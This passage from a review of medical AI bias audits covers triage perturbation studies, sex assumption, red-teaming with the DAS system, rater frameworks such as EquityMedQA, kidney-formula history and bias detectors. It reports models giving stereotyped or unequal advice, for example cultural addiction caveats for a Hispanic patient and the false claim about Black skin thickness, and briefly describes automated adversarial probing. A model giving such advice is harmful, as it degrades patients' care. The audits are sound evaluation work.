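All six models gave the same level on nearly every rerun of an unchanged case, so the added line caused most of these changes. (Aljohani and colleagues dropped a tenth model from the analysis because its answers matched across reruns in fewer than 4% of cases.) But the changes aren't necessarily responses to race, because each case is compared with a version that has no added line, and a change after "White" counts too. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model changed its level for 15.9% of children after "White", 19.0% after "Non-Hispanic Black" and 15.6% after "Hispanic". Out of 352 children, it moved six more to a less urgent level after "Non-Hispanic Black" than after "White", a difference that could easily be chance.

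Housing had a clearer effect. When the line listed stable housing, the same model moved 18.2% of children to a less urgent level and 0.6% to a more urgent one. When it listed homelessness or unstable housing, the model moved 2.6% down and 15.6% up. Children with stable homes would therefore wait longer, the reverse of what most people would expect. The prompt had ruled out housing as a reason, though a nurse might defend giving an unhoused child priority. By contrast, when the line listed an active substance use disorder, the model moved 19.9% of children to a less urgent level, compared with 10.8% when the line ruled out substance use.

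The fine-tuned model did much better. It still responded to clinical information in the added line, raising the urgency of every case when the line said that the child was having a seizure. However, the researchers had trained it on levels assigned by nurses, and several studies have found that nurses' triage levels differ by patients' race and language. If other details in the notes reflect those differences, the model could have learned them without responding to an added line. Its result on the handbook cases is also less impressive than it looks, because its training data included 245 expert-written cases in the same style and may have included the test cases themselves.

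These audits count changed decisions but don't measure which were harmful. Young and Matthews summarise another triage audit that used patient outcomes to judge the changes. Models reprioritised patients harmfully when the case mentioned psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. This design is probably the most useful for a hospital, because it separates harmless changes in triage level from those that move a sick patient back in the queue. The findings also suggest that an audit limited to race and sex could miss the patients most at risk.

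### Assumed sex and tone of voice

Clinical notes sometimes omit a patient's sex, and a model may assume one. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases in which sex should not affect the first diagnostic steps. They omitted the patient's sex and told four models to answer "male" or "female". GPT-4o mini chose female 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male.

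The evidence for the pattern by specialty is weaker than "every" suggests. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, which each model labelled ten times. Much of the effect also came from instructing the models to choose. When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini declined every time, Claude in 84% of runs, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. A hospital can avoid much of the effect by allowing "unknown" in any field a model fills in.

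The researchers then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. In 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, at least one diagnosis appeared on only the man's or only the woman's list. Some of this difference was probably random variation, but the study can't show how much because it reports no comparison between two lists for the same sex. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women fell from 0.76 to 0.50, where 1 means identical lists.

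Patients also differ in how they write. An anxious patient may hedge every sentence, while another may use slang or exclamation marks. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to rewrite patients' messages and summaries, changing or removing the patient's gender or making the patient sound more uncertain or more expressive. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, a medical model called Palmyra-Med and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, then assessed whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources.

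Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. This is plausible, but their measure doesn't quite establish it. They used mutual information, which shows how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the rewritten ones. It also tends to be lower when the answers vary little, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommended it for 2% of patients and never changed an answer would score about 0.10, using natural logarithms. Students who recommended it for 40% and changed one answer in ten would score about 0.35, so they would appear more consistent than the model even though only they changed any answers. The same problem affects the question about tests, which the models nearly always recommended.

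Clinicians' wording can also affect a model's recommendations. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which even one stigmatizing sentence in a case moved triage models toward less aggressive treatment, and more such language moved them further. If this holds for current models, a belittling phrase in an old note could affect a patient's care years later, whatever their race or sex. A classifier that finds such phrases in notes, like the one trained at Mount Sinai, would then be useful for filtering a model's input as well as its output.

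### Tests designed to provoke bias

In red-teaming, testers look for whatever change to a case will make a model fail, rather than using a fixed set of changes as in an ordinary audit. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates this search, called DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic). An AI agent reads a case and the model's first answer, then picks the change most likely to produce a different answer. The researchers tested 15 models on 415 scenarios that doctors had selected or written because they seemed likely to expose bias.

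| What the agent changed | Share of tests in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Patient's identity, such as ethnicity, housing or income | 24.0% |
| Patient's language, such as limited English, slang or Spanish | 23.9% |
| Patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| An added sentence that invites a reasoning error | 81.1% |

The headline result, that cues altered the advice in 81% of fairness tests, comes entirely from the last row. Those cues are sentences that might appeal to a senior doctor's opinion or a recent memorable case. They can mislead a model about any patient, so the 81% is evidence of poor reasoning under pressure, not of unequal treatment by race or sex. The figure for identity changes is 24%, but this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use either, because the agent chose each change for its likely effect. Hospitals would find the cases in which a change of identity alone altered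 the advice more useful than the average, since staff could read them and decide whether the new advice was worse.

Other researchers look for associations that a model doesn't express openly. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, start from the premise that current models pass tests for explicit bias, though they don't test this themselves. They adapted a psychological test of word associations. A model receives a list of words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" and must assign each one to, say, white patients or Black patients. The score is

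bias = share of positive words given to the favoured group + share of negative words given to the other group − 1

If a model assigns 9 of 10 positive words to white patients and 8 of 10 negative words to Black patients, its bias score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. Random assignment scores about zero. The average across ten models and 24 subjects was 0.38, with race highest at 0.61. GPT-4o followed the stereotype almost every time when it sorted words about compliance between white and Black patients, scoring 0.997.

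In a second test, the models wrote short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black, and then had to choose which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". Across all subjects, 66.4% of the decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both tests force a choice that a clinician would rarely have to make. The experiment on assumed sex showed that models may decline to guess when the prompt allows it.

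The paper's abstract reports that stronger associations on one test predicted discriminatory decisions on the other, but the odds ratios in its results are all below 1, which means the opposite. For gender, the ratio was 0.055, so a one-point rise in the association score went with about 95% lower odds of a stereotyped decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that safety training blocks the most obvious stereotypes and lets subtler ones through, but they didn't test this explanation. Models' associations were strongest on health insurance, yet GPT-4o's decisions there leaned slightly against the stereotype. A high association score is therefore poor evidence that a model will treat patients unequally, though it may still be a reason to check.

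### Audits that found little or no difference

In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) had four models write discharge instructions for 100 real hospital encounters of patients with HIV, each under four racial or ethnic labels. The instructions were similar in sentiment, readability and vocabulary across groups. However, these measures could miss differences in the care recommended, such as a follow-up appointment left out of one group's instructions.

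Studies of pain treatment examined the models' decisions directly. A team led by a different Young gave 40 real pain cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex. Neither trait affected the models' pain ratings, their choice of opioid or the dose. Young and Matthews note that the smallest difference this study could have detected is unknown, though their own much larger pain audit also found almost no disparities. These results contrast sharply with those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on similar cases, so language models may have improved on race and pain in particular.

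Vohra and Ravikiran gave a language model applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, changing only the names. They announced their 36 comparisons in advance, which prevents researchers from reporting only the striking results. None showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

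### Which findings repeat

Housing and income produce the most consistent differences. They appear in the *Nature Medicine* study, the gastroenterology study, the paediatric triage audit and the study by Ji and colleagues that introduced EquityGuard, which together represent at least three separate teams. The direction varies, since models gave unhoused patients more mental health referrals in one study and more urgent triage in another, so the studies do not consistently show who is worse off.

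Race has a less consistent effect. It mattered in the early GPT-3.5 work and in the *Nature Medicine* study, but hardly at all in recent studies of pain or in the outcome-based triage audit. One possible reason is that developers train models to be more careful with race and sex than with homelessness or addiction. Some evidence against this explanation comes from the decision test by Jia and colleagues, where socioeconomic status showed the least bias of the six categories.

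The most widely repeated finding is that models differ, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about any other. In each of the triage audits, some models changed their answers several times as often as others, and the four models asked to guess a patient's sex differed in which sex they favored. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably helps. The larger GPT-OSS model was barely more consistent than the smaller one, MedGemma did worse than a general model a quarter of its size, and the smallest Qwen3 model had a lower bias score than the largest in Jia's word test.

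The table lists what each audit tested.

| Audit | Cases | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 400 real, from published reports | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Omar, Soffer and colleagues | 500 real, 500 synthetic | Nine, commercial and open |
| Hanna and colleagues | 100 real | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 100 invented | Ten |
| Bai and colleagues | One invented | GPT-4 |
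| Gourabathina and colleagues, gender and tone | 50 online posts, 50 cancer cases written by GPT-4 | GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, Palmyra-Med |
| Pan and colleagues, bias tests | 415 selected or written scenarios | 15, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | 50 invented | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek |
| Jia and colleagues | Word lists and invented profiles | Ten, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 |
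| Aljohani and colleagues | 352 real, 245 handbook cases | Ten, all open |

Developers have replaced every commercial model named here with newer versions, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The results for open models may stay relevant longer, because a hospital can keep running the same version for years.

Even the audits based on real patients added the identity artificially, usually as a label or an extra line. In an actual chart, a patient's circumstances appear in many small details, and a model may respond to those differently. Invented cases also tend to be complete and clearly written. GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters changed its triage level for 26% of the handbook cases after a line about race or language was added, but for 53% of the real visits. Most of the other models in that audit also changed their triage levels less often on the handbook cases, so tests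 on invented patients may well understate how easily an irrelevant detail changes the advice for real ones.

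## The view that bias is a judgement of harm made by informed people

The audits described so far count changes in a model's advice, but they don't establish whether a change wronged anyone. A nurse may defend moving a child with unstable housing up the queue, while the parent of a child who then waits longer may think it unfair. Testing more cases would measure the effect more precisely but wouldn't settle their disagreement.

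People who define bias as a harm think this is the normal situation in medicine. A polite answer can repeat a false belief about Black patients, so wording is a poor guide to bias. A difference between groups may be good care, and identical treatment can do harm. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so a chatbot that recommends it equally often to pregnant and non-pregnant women endangers the pregnant ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of medicine, and often of how the health system has treated the patients concerned. On this view, people with that knowledge have to read the answers.

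The view also covers harmful omissions. Suppose a patient asks why people of their ethnicity die more often of a certain cancer, and the chatbot replies that people in this group tend to have more advanced disease at diagnosis. That may be true, but if the chatbot doesn't mention that the group has less access to screening, the patient may conclude that its members are to blame. No sentence in the answer is prejudiced, so only a reader who knows about the difference in screening would object.

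### Six kinds of bias and three rating forms

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of this approach. Most of the team worked at Google, and they tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's 2023 medical model. In an earlier Google study, physicians had assessed bias only by judging whether an answer contained anything "inapplicable or inaccurate for any particular medical demographic". The team broadened this to six kinds of bias after consulting nine US experts on equity and five physicians, and studying Med-PaLM 2's failures.

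| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some people | An answer about joint health says young people are not at risk |
| Leaves out some people's experience | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes | An answer about a "strong" woman who wants an unmedicated birth uses a stereotyped term for her |
| Omits social causes of unequal health | An answer about late cancer diagnosis doesn't mention access to care |
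| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease repeats a derogatory stereotype from the question |
| Could withhold care or information | An answer about malaria is detailed for one group and poor for another |

The team added the fifth kind after seeing Med-PaLM 2 make this mistake. Here the model fails to reject a stereotype, which is the reverse of IBM's problem with counter-speech.

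Raters used three rubrics. With the first, they rated a single answer as having no bias, minor bias or significant bias, and ticked the kinds that applied. With the second, they compared two answers to the same question and chose the more biased one or called a tie. This rubric suits a hospital choosing between models. On ordinary health questions, health equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than the older Med-PaLM in 19.3% of comparisons and more biased in 2.0%. Physicians saw far less difference, judging Med-PaLM 2 less biased in 2.9% and more biased in 1.1%. The third rubric is for counterfactual pairs, some of which differ in a detail such as where the patient lives rather than in identity.

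### EquityMedQA and its raters

The team also published EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions and question pairs meant to provoke biased answers. Med-PaLM 2 generated 3,558 of them as variations on 121 questions. For each of those 121, at least one physician had found the model's earlier answer biased. Raters judged the answers to only 661 of the variations.

Some of the questions are openly prejudiced, but others are innocent. One comes from a person with a low income and no insurance who is coughing up blood and wants lung cancer screening. Another describes a Black patient in intensive care who is increasingly short of breath while the oxygen monitor shows 98%. These monitors can read too high on dark skin, so an answer that didn't mention this could be dangerous.

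The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts (five of whom also had medical training) and 262 members of the US public (called consumers in the study). They produced 17,099 ratings. Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions, so the EquityMedQA questions do provoke more biased answers. Physicians found bias in a similar share of the EquityMedQA answers, 14.1%.

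The groups disagreed much more on a set of 240 questions, 140 ordinary and 100 provocative. Several people in each group rated every answer, so the results depend on how their votes are combined as well as on who voted.

| Raters | Share of all ratings that reported bias | Share of answers that a majority rated as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 8.0% |
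| Consumers | 42.9% | 21.0% |

The rate of bias for essentially the same answers could therefore be anything from 1.7% to 42.9%. A company that wanted a low figure could get one by hiring only physicians and counting majority votes.

Consumers' ratings also varied by age and race. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 and over in 22%. Black consumers reported it in 59% of ratings and White consumers in 37%, a difference that remained significant after adjustment for age and gender. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have a wider range of perspectives, or may report bias as a precaution when they lack the expertise to be sure. Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't separate them. Consumers complicate the view that informed people should judge bias, because they know how it feels to receive such an answer but often can't tell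 whether it is medically right.

### When two patients should get different answers

Many tests of medical models assume that changing a patient's identity should leave the answer unchanged. Such an invariance test works well for checking whether race affects the pain relief a model recommends, but the right answer often depends on identity. Doctors check for pregnancy before they prescribe isotretinoin. They diagnose hirsutism, a male pattern of hair growth, only in women. They also ask about Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry when deciding whom to test for BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast cancer and are more common in that group. In these cases, an invariance test would fail a model for correctly changing its answer and pass it for wrongly keeping the answer the same.

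| | Model gives the same answer | Model gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal answers are the same | Passes, usually rightly | Fails, usually rightly |
| The ideal answers differ | Passes, wrongly | Fails, even if both answers are right |

If the ideal answers differ in 20 of 100 pairs, a perfect model will have a flip rate of 20%, while a model that ignores pregnancy could have a flip rate of 0%.

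Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, ran a test of this type on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They changed only the pronouns in about 23,000 medical questions and expected the model's reasoning to stay the same. Hirsutism and a history of breast cancer were among the clinical findings that most often accompanied a shift in reasoning. Both mean something different to a doctor when the patient is "he" rather than "she", so at least some of the shifts were probably medically correct.

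Pfohl and colleagues designed their counterfactual form to avoid this mistake. Raters first said whether the ideal answers to the two questions differed, then described how the model's actual answers differed, and only then decided whether the pair showed bias. Without the first step, a rater has no standard for judging a difference and may not notice that two identical answers should have differed.

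On 102 handwritten pairs, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity experts in 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed in content, as an invariance test would predict. When they thought the ideal answers differed, the similarity of the actual answers was not clearly related to the bias they reported. The form's results therefore match those of the invariance test where that test already works, but are not yet clear where it fails. Pfohl and colleagues say this part needs refinement. The pairs came from only eight question templates, so they cover little of medicine.

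Other researchers decide in advance which differences are acceptable. Bellibatlu and colleagues exempt differences in one direction only. For a patient with limited English, for example, they accept a shorter wait for follow-up or an extra referral, but not a longer wait. They give age no exemption because emergency staff are known both to underrate older patients' urgency and to treat them too aggressively at the end of life, and an exemption in either direction would hide one of these harms. Their reasoning is careful, but they chose the directions themselves and no clinicians reviewed them. Aljohani and colleagues call every change in triage level "counterfactual sensitivity" and keep "potential bias" for changes due to details with no clinical relevance, so they also had to decide which details are clinically relevant.

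*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical models, uses a single question to cover both stereotyping and advice that is unsafe for a group because of age, sex, pregnancy or ancestry. The evaluator can answer "maybe" if the text doesn't settle the matter, which is a sensible option that Pfohl's form for single answers lacks. But a hospital that saw only the share of "yes" answers couldn't tell whether its chatbot was stereotyping patients or recommending the wrong drug to pregnant women.

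#### Teaching models to treat people differently

Fairness tests outside medicine have the same weakness. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 by ignoring every difference between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. In one, the model must choose which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the answer is the baseball cap.

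They score models in two ways:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of questions on which the model rightly treats the groups differently, B the number on which it picks the wrong group, and C the number on which it wrongly treats the groups the same. D and E count the questions on which it picks one group or the other when it should treat them equally. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly draws a distinction in 200 of 1,000 "equal" ones, its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these measures.

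Wang and colleagues also found that instructing a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer after such an instruction. This matters for hospitals, which might well put a similar instruction in a chatbot's prompt. The prompt for Med-PaLM 2 in Pfohl's study had one. But the questions don't include medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

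A prompt that separates the two decisions may work better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a situation justified different treatment and then answer. This is close to the order of questions on Pfohl's counterfactual form. The two-step prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But that score doesn't penalise a model for drawing distinctions it shouldn't, and the tests reflect contestable values, such as support for affirmative action. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first question, the final decision didn't always improve.

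### The race coefficient in kidney formulas

The race-adjusted kidney formula shows how hard it can be to say whether a difference is justified. Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that a widely used 1999 formula raised this estimate by 21% for Black patients, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. Later versions raised it by 16% or 8%.

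US doctors may refer a patient for a kidney transplant once the patient's estimated kidney function falls below 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 would score 21.8 after the 21% race adjustment and not yet qualify. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended a formula without race, and the US transplant network made it compulsory in July 2022. Transplant centres then had to give Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, 109 of 274 Black patients gained an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 gained nothing because the centre couldn't find the old laboratory results needed to prove their case.

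The old formula looks plainly biased, but the new one also has errors that differ by race. Endocrine News reports that in the study that introduced the race-free formula, it underestimated kidney function in Black participants and overestimated it in everyone else. For Black participants, the median error was an overestimate of 3.7 units with the old formula and an underestimate of 3.6 with the new one.

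A low estimate of kidney function gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a cancer doctor to reduce the dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation based on 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Removing the race term from the older formula increased the number who would have had a reduced dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Removing the term this way produces lower estimates than the 2021 formula does, so the simulation probably overstates the effect of switching to the 2021 formula. International guidelines still advise against using race.

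Better measurement can remove much of this conflict, because nobody has to decide which group should bear the error if a test is accurate enough for both. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies that compared estimates with direct measurements. Formulas based on cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, gave results that were on average 0.5 units too high in Black patients and 0.1 units too low in others.

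The history of the race coefficient is also a problem for the view that experts should define bias. Most kidney specialists used the coefficient for two decades, so a panel of physicians in 2010 would probably have said that the ideal answers for a Black and a White patient differed. A simple invariance test would have flagged the difference.

### How well the raters agreed

Five physicians and five equity experts rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers to nine questions on racial misconceptions, which Omiye and colleagues had put to commercial models. Med-PaLM 2 still recommended the race coefficient, and gave a 21% increase for a formula whose actual increase was 16%. Most raters didn't mark such answers as biased.

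The result on skin thickness was worse. Med-PaLM 2's answer included the false claim that Black skin is thicker than White skin, but only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts reported bias. The older Med-PaLM had given the correct answer, that thickness is unrelated to colour. When the equity experts compared the two answers, two thought the false one was less biased and one thought the correct one was. The typical rating took about a minute. Pfohl and colleagues accept that their procedure "may be less sensitive than desired", and mention tiredness and the breadth of topics as possible causes.

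Agreement on the mixed set was also weak. The study measured it with two statistics that correct for chance. Randolph's kappa assumes that two raters who guessed would each say "biased" half the time, while Krippendorff's alpha uses the rate at which raters actually said it. Physicians scored 0.74 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The kappa means that two physicians gave the same verdict on about 86.9% of answers. But because they reported bias only 7.8% of the time, two physicians who did so at random would have agreed on 85.6%. Alpha compares these figures:

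alpha = (0.869 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) = 0.09

Agreement measured by alpha was 0.12 among equity experts and 0.02 among consumers. These physicians hardly agreed on which answers were biased, yet their plain percentage agreement would be 0.87. IBM reports the same figure for Granite Guardian's annotators but doesn't name the statistic.

In reply, Pfohl and colleagues argue that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor ratings. Chance-corrected scores can be low even when raters mostly agree, and raters may disagree because their perspectives differ. Physicians may look for biological explanations of poor health and equity experts for social ones, while consumers may draw on their own lives.

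This view suits some kinds of bias. For example, reasonable people can disagree about whether a short reply on diabetes should mention the price of food. The view also explains why the three groups reported different rates, but it is less convincing as an explanation of disagreement within a group. It doesn't work for the claim about skin thickness, which is false from any perspective. It would probably help to have specialists check the facts against current guidance and a wider group, including patients, judge omissions and tone.

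### The palliative care study

In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) used Pfohl's forms in a single specialty to assess answers from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Three palliative care physicians, two in Montreal and one in London, attended a training session and then independently rated every answer.

The researchers wrote 100 direct questions, most of which contained a biased premise, for example by asking whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. They also wrote 84 pairs of cases. One case in each pair described a reference patient, who was White, was 30 years old or had cancer. The other changed one or more of these details, for instance to a Hispanic patient, a 90-year-old or someone with dementia.

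The physicians reported bias in 33% of ratings on the direct questions and 26% on the pairs. The most common fault in the direct answers was accepting a biased premise. One question suggested that pain is a natural part of ageing and asked whether patients over 85 with cancer pain should see a specialist. GPT-4o correctly recommended the referral but accepted the premise. All three physicians found the answer biased, but one called the bias minor and two called it major.

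In one pair, a dying patient in severe pain was White in one version and Hispanic in the other. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both, so the flip rate for that decision would be zero. But for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three physicians called this stereotyping, and two thought it could lead a doctor to withhold opioids. Expert readers are most useful in cases like this, because counting decisions or filtering for prejudiced language would be unlikely to detect the stereotyping.

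Such unanimity was rare. At least one physician reported bias in 57% of the pairs, but two or more did so in only 15%. If three physicians had each flagged 26% of the pairs at random, at least one would have flagged 59% and at least two would have flagged 17%. The actual figures are so close to these that the ratings provide little evidence about which pairs were biased. Specialist knowledge and a training session evidently weren't enough to make the physicians agree.

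The physicians seemed to agree more on whether the ideal answers should differ. They said no in 91% of ratings and were unanimous on 67 of the 84 pairs. But agreement corrected for chance was again poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16. This may be partly because the question is ambiguous. A dying 90-year-old in pain should receive opioids just as a 30-year-old should, but usually at a lower starting dose, so a rater could defend either answer.

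Akhras and colleagues also suggest that low agreement may reflect real differences between physicians. They prefer counting an answer as biased if any one physician objects, because in practice doctors with different thresholds will read the same answer. This is cautious, but the measured rate of bias rises with the size of the panel. If ten physicians each flagged 26% of pairs at random, 95% of pairs would have at least one objection.

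Neither study shows how current models behave, because Google and OpenAI have since replaced Med-PaLM 2 and that version of GPT-4o. Most of the questions were also designed to provoke bias. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* tested five models, including OpenAI's later o3, on ordinary cases from Kenya. Both the models and the Kenyan clinicians received nearly perfect ratings on demographic and socio-economic bias. This fits the 3.0% rate of bias that equity experts reported for ordinary questions in Pfohl's study. But the raters in Kenya were physicians, the group that reported the least bias on Pfohl's mixed set.

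## Whether a classifier that reads one answer can catch unequal care

A hospital can expect a classifier that checks every answer to catch most bias if the bias is visible in the text. But the classifier could pass every answer from a chatbot that tells one group of patients to stay at home more often than another, because that bias is a difference between groups.

### The argument from a single answer

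Suppose a chatbot advises two equally ill groups of 1,000 patients each. It refers 60% of group A and 45% of group B to a doctor, and tells everyone else to rest, drink fluids and call if the pain lasts more than two days. All the patients have borderline symptoms, so a doctor who read any one answer would find it acceptable.

The chatbot told 400 patients in group A and 550 in group B to stay at home. If it had treated group B as it treated group A, it would have referred another 150 patients in group B, so its answers to those 150 were unfair. A classifier that reads only the answers can't pick them out, because all 950 stay-at-home answers have the same text and get the same score. It must flag all of them or none, and if it flags them all, only 150 of the flags, or 16%, are right.

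The answers don't have to match word for word. Let r be the text of an answer, D the decision it contains, and W = 1 if the chatbot wronged the patient. The argument assumes that

P(r | D, W = 1) = P(r | D, W = 0)

In other words, among patients who receive the same decision, the chatbot writes the same range of texts to those it wrongs as to the rest. Bayes' rule then gives P(W = 1 | r) = P(W = 1 | D), which is 16% for every stay-at-home answer, however the chatbot phrases it. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because whether the chatbot wronged a patient depends on what it would have told them if they had belonged to the other group, and the text doesn't contain that information.

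In medicine, bias is often visible in the text of a single answer. A chatbot may give a stereotyped reason, as GPT-4o did when it added advice about culture and fear of addiction for a dying Hispanic patient. It may state a falsehood, such as the claim that Black skin is thicker. It may also leave out something important, which a reader with medical knowledge can notice.

Some advice, such as telling a patient with crushing chest pain to rest at home, is bad enough that a good medical guardrail should flag it whatever the patient's race. The argument therefore applies only to unequal care within the range that doctors accept. That range is probably widest in areas such as pain care, where treatment depends on judgement.

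### Tests on stereotypes and logic puzzles

In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (2025), Majumdar, Chen and colleagues tested detectors on 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets. The texts include hateful posts, stereotypes and sentences that link occupations to a gender. About 70% are biased, and these are labeled by which of nine traits they target. The researchers wanted a way to audit the text used to train AI models, which is not what Meta built Llama Guard 3 to do.

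They gave Llama Guard 3 and a general model, Llama 3.1, a written policy and the ten labelled examples most relevant to each text. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on about half of the collection. The table shows F1 scores on six of the datasets, all of which include some harmless text.

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
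|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful and toxic posts | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text written by a model | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| RedditBias | Stereotypes | 67% | 80% | 85% |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36% | 76% | 77% |
| BBQ | Stereotypes, as answers to questions | 17% | 74% | 95% |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0% | 92% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 matched the others on hateful and toxic text, but it missed most of the stereotypes in StereoSet and BBQ and caught none of the biased sentences in BEC-Pro. A biased medical answer is likely to resemble these subtler texts more than a hateful post.

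Across the whole collection, Llama Guard 3 scored 75%, Llama 3.1 89% and DeBERTa 94%. Because 70% of the texts were biased, a detector that flagged everything would score about 82%, which is better than Llama Guard 3. However, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged the smallest share of harmless texts, at 19%, compared with 23% for DeBERTa and 56% for Llama 3.1.

DeBERTa's 94% is impressive for a small model that takes about a tenth of a second per text, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same result. The researchers trained it on other texts from the same twelve datasets, and its perfect score on BEC-Pro suggests that those sentences follow patterns that are easy to learn. The classifier for stigmatizing language lost almost a third of its score when it moved from New York notes to Boston ones, and moving from online comments to medical advice is a much bigger change. False alarms would also be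 a problem, because if 1% of a chatbot's answers were biased and DeBERTa kept the same error rates, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

Detectors also protect some groups better than others. For each trait, Majumdar and colleagues measured how often a model failed to identify that trait in texts that attacked it. The gap in miss rates between the best and worst traits was 21 percentage points for DeBERTa and 76 for Llama Guard 3. The models they tested were consistently weaker on nationality and physical appearance. The weakness on appearance is a concern for medicine, where prejudice about body weight is common.

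Texts that attacked two traits at once were even harder for the fine-tuned models to detect. DeBERTa's miss rate differed by up to 31 points between texts that attacked both gender and race and texts that attacked only one of them. For gender and sexual orientation, the gap was 28 points. Llama 3.1 had smaller gaps of 9 and 16 points, but it raised far more false alarms. In the gastroenterology audit, some of the largest effects were for combined identities, such as unhoused Black patients and Black transgender women, so a hospital should test a detector on such combinations.

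*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) uses a different kind of test. A model receives a list of people and a set of clues, and must work out facts such as each person's job. In the stereotypical version of a puzzle, Alice might be a nurse and Ben a doctor. The anti-stereotypical version swaps the jobs but keeps the logic of the clues the same. A neutral version replaces the names with labels such as "Person A".

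All the models made fewer mistakes when the solution fitted the stereotype. On the largest puzzles in the gendered category, correcting Llama 3.1's answers took an average of 1.34 swaps in the stereotypical version and 1.66 in the anti-stereotypical one. A stereotype about who is likely to be a nurse can evidently interfere with a model's reasoning on problems that don't depend on it.

The researchers then gave the larger puzzles and Llama 3.1's solutions to Llama Guard 4, with instructions to look for implicit bias. It flagged one or two puzzles in each set of 504 with gendered names, and none of the neutral ones. Including Llama 3.1's written reasoning made almost no difference. Every flag concerned a puzzle about health conditions and was categorized not as bias but as defamation, which is meant for damaging falsehoods about real people.

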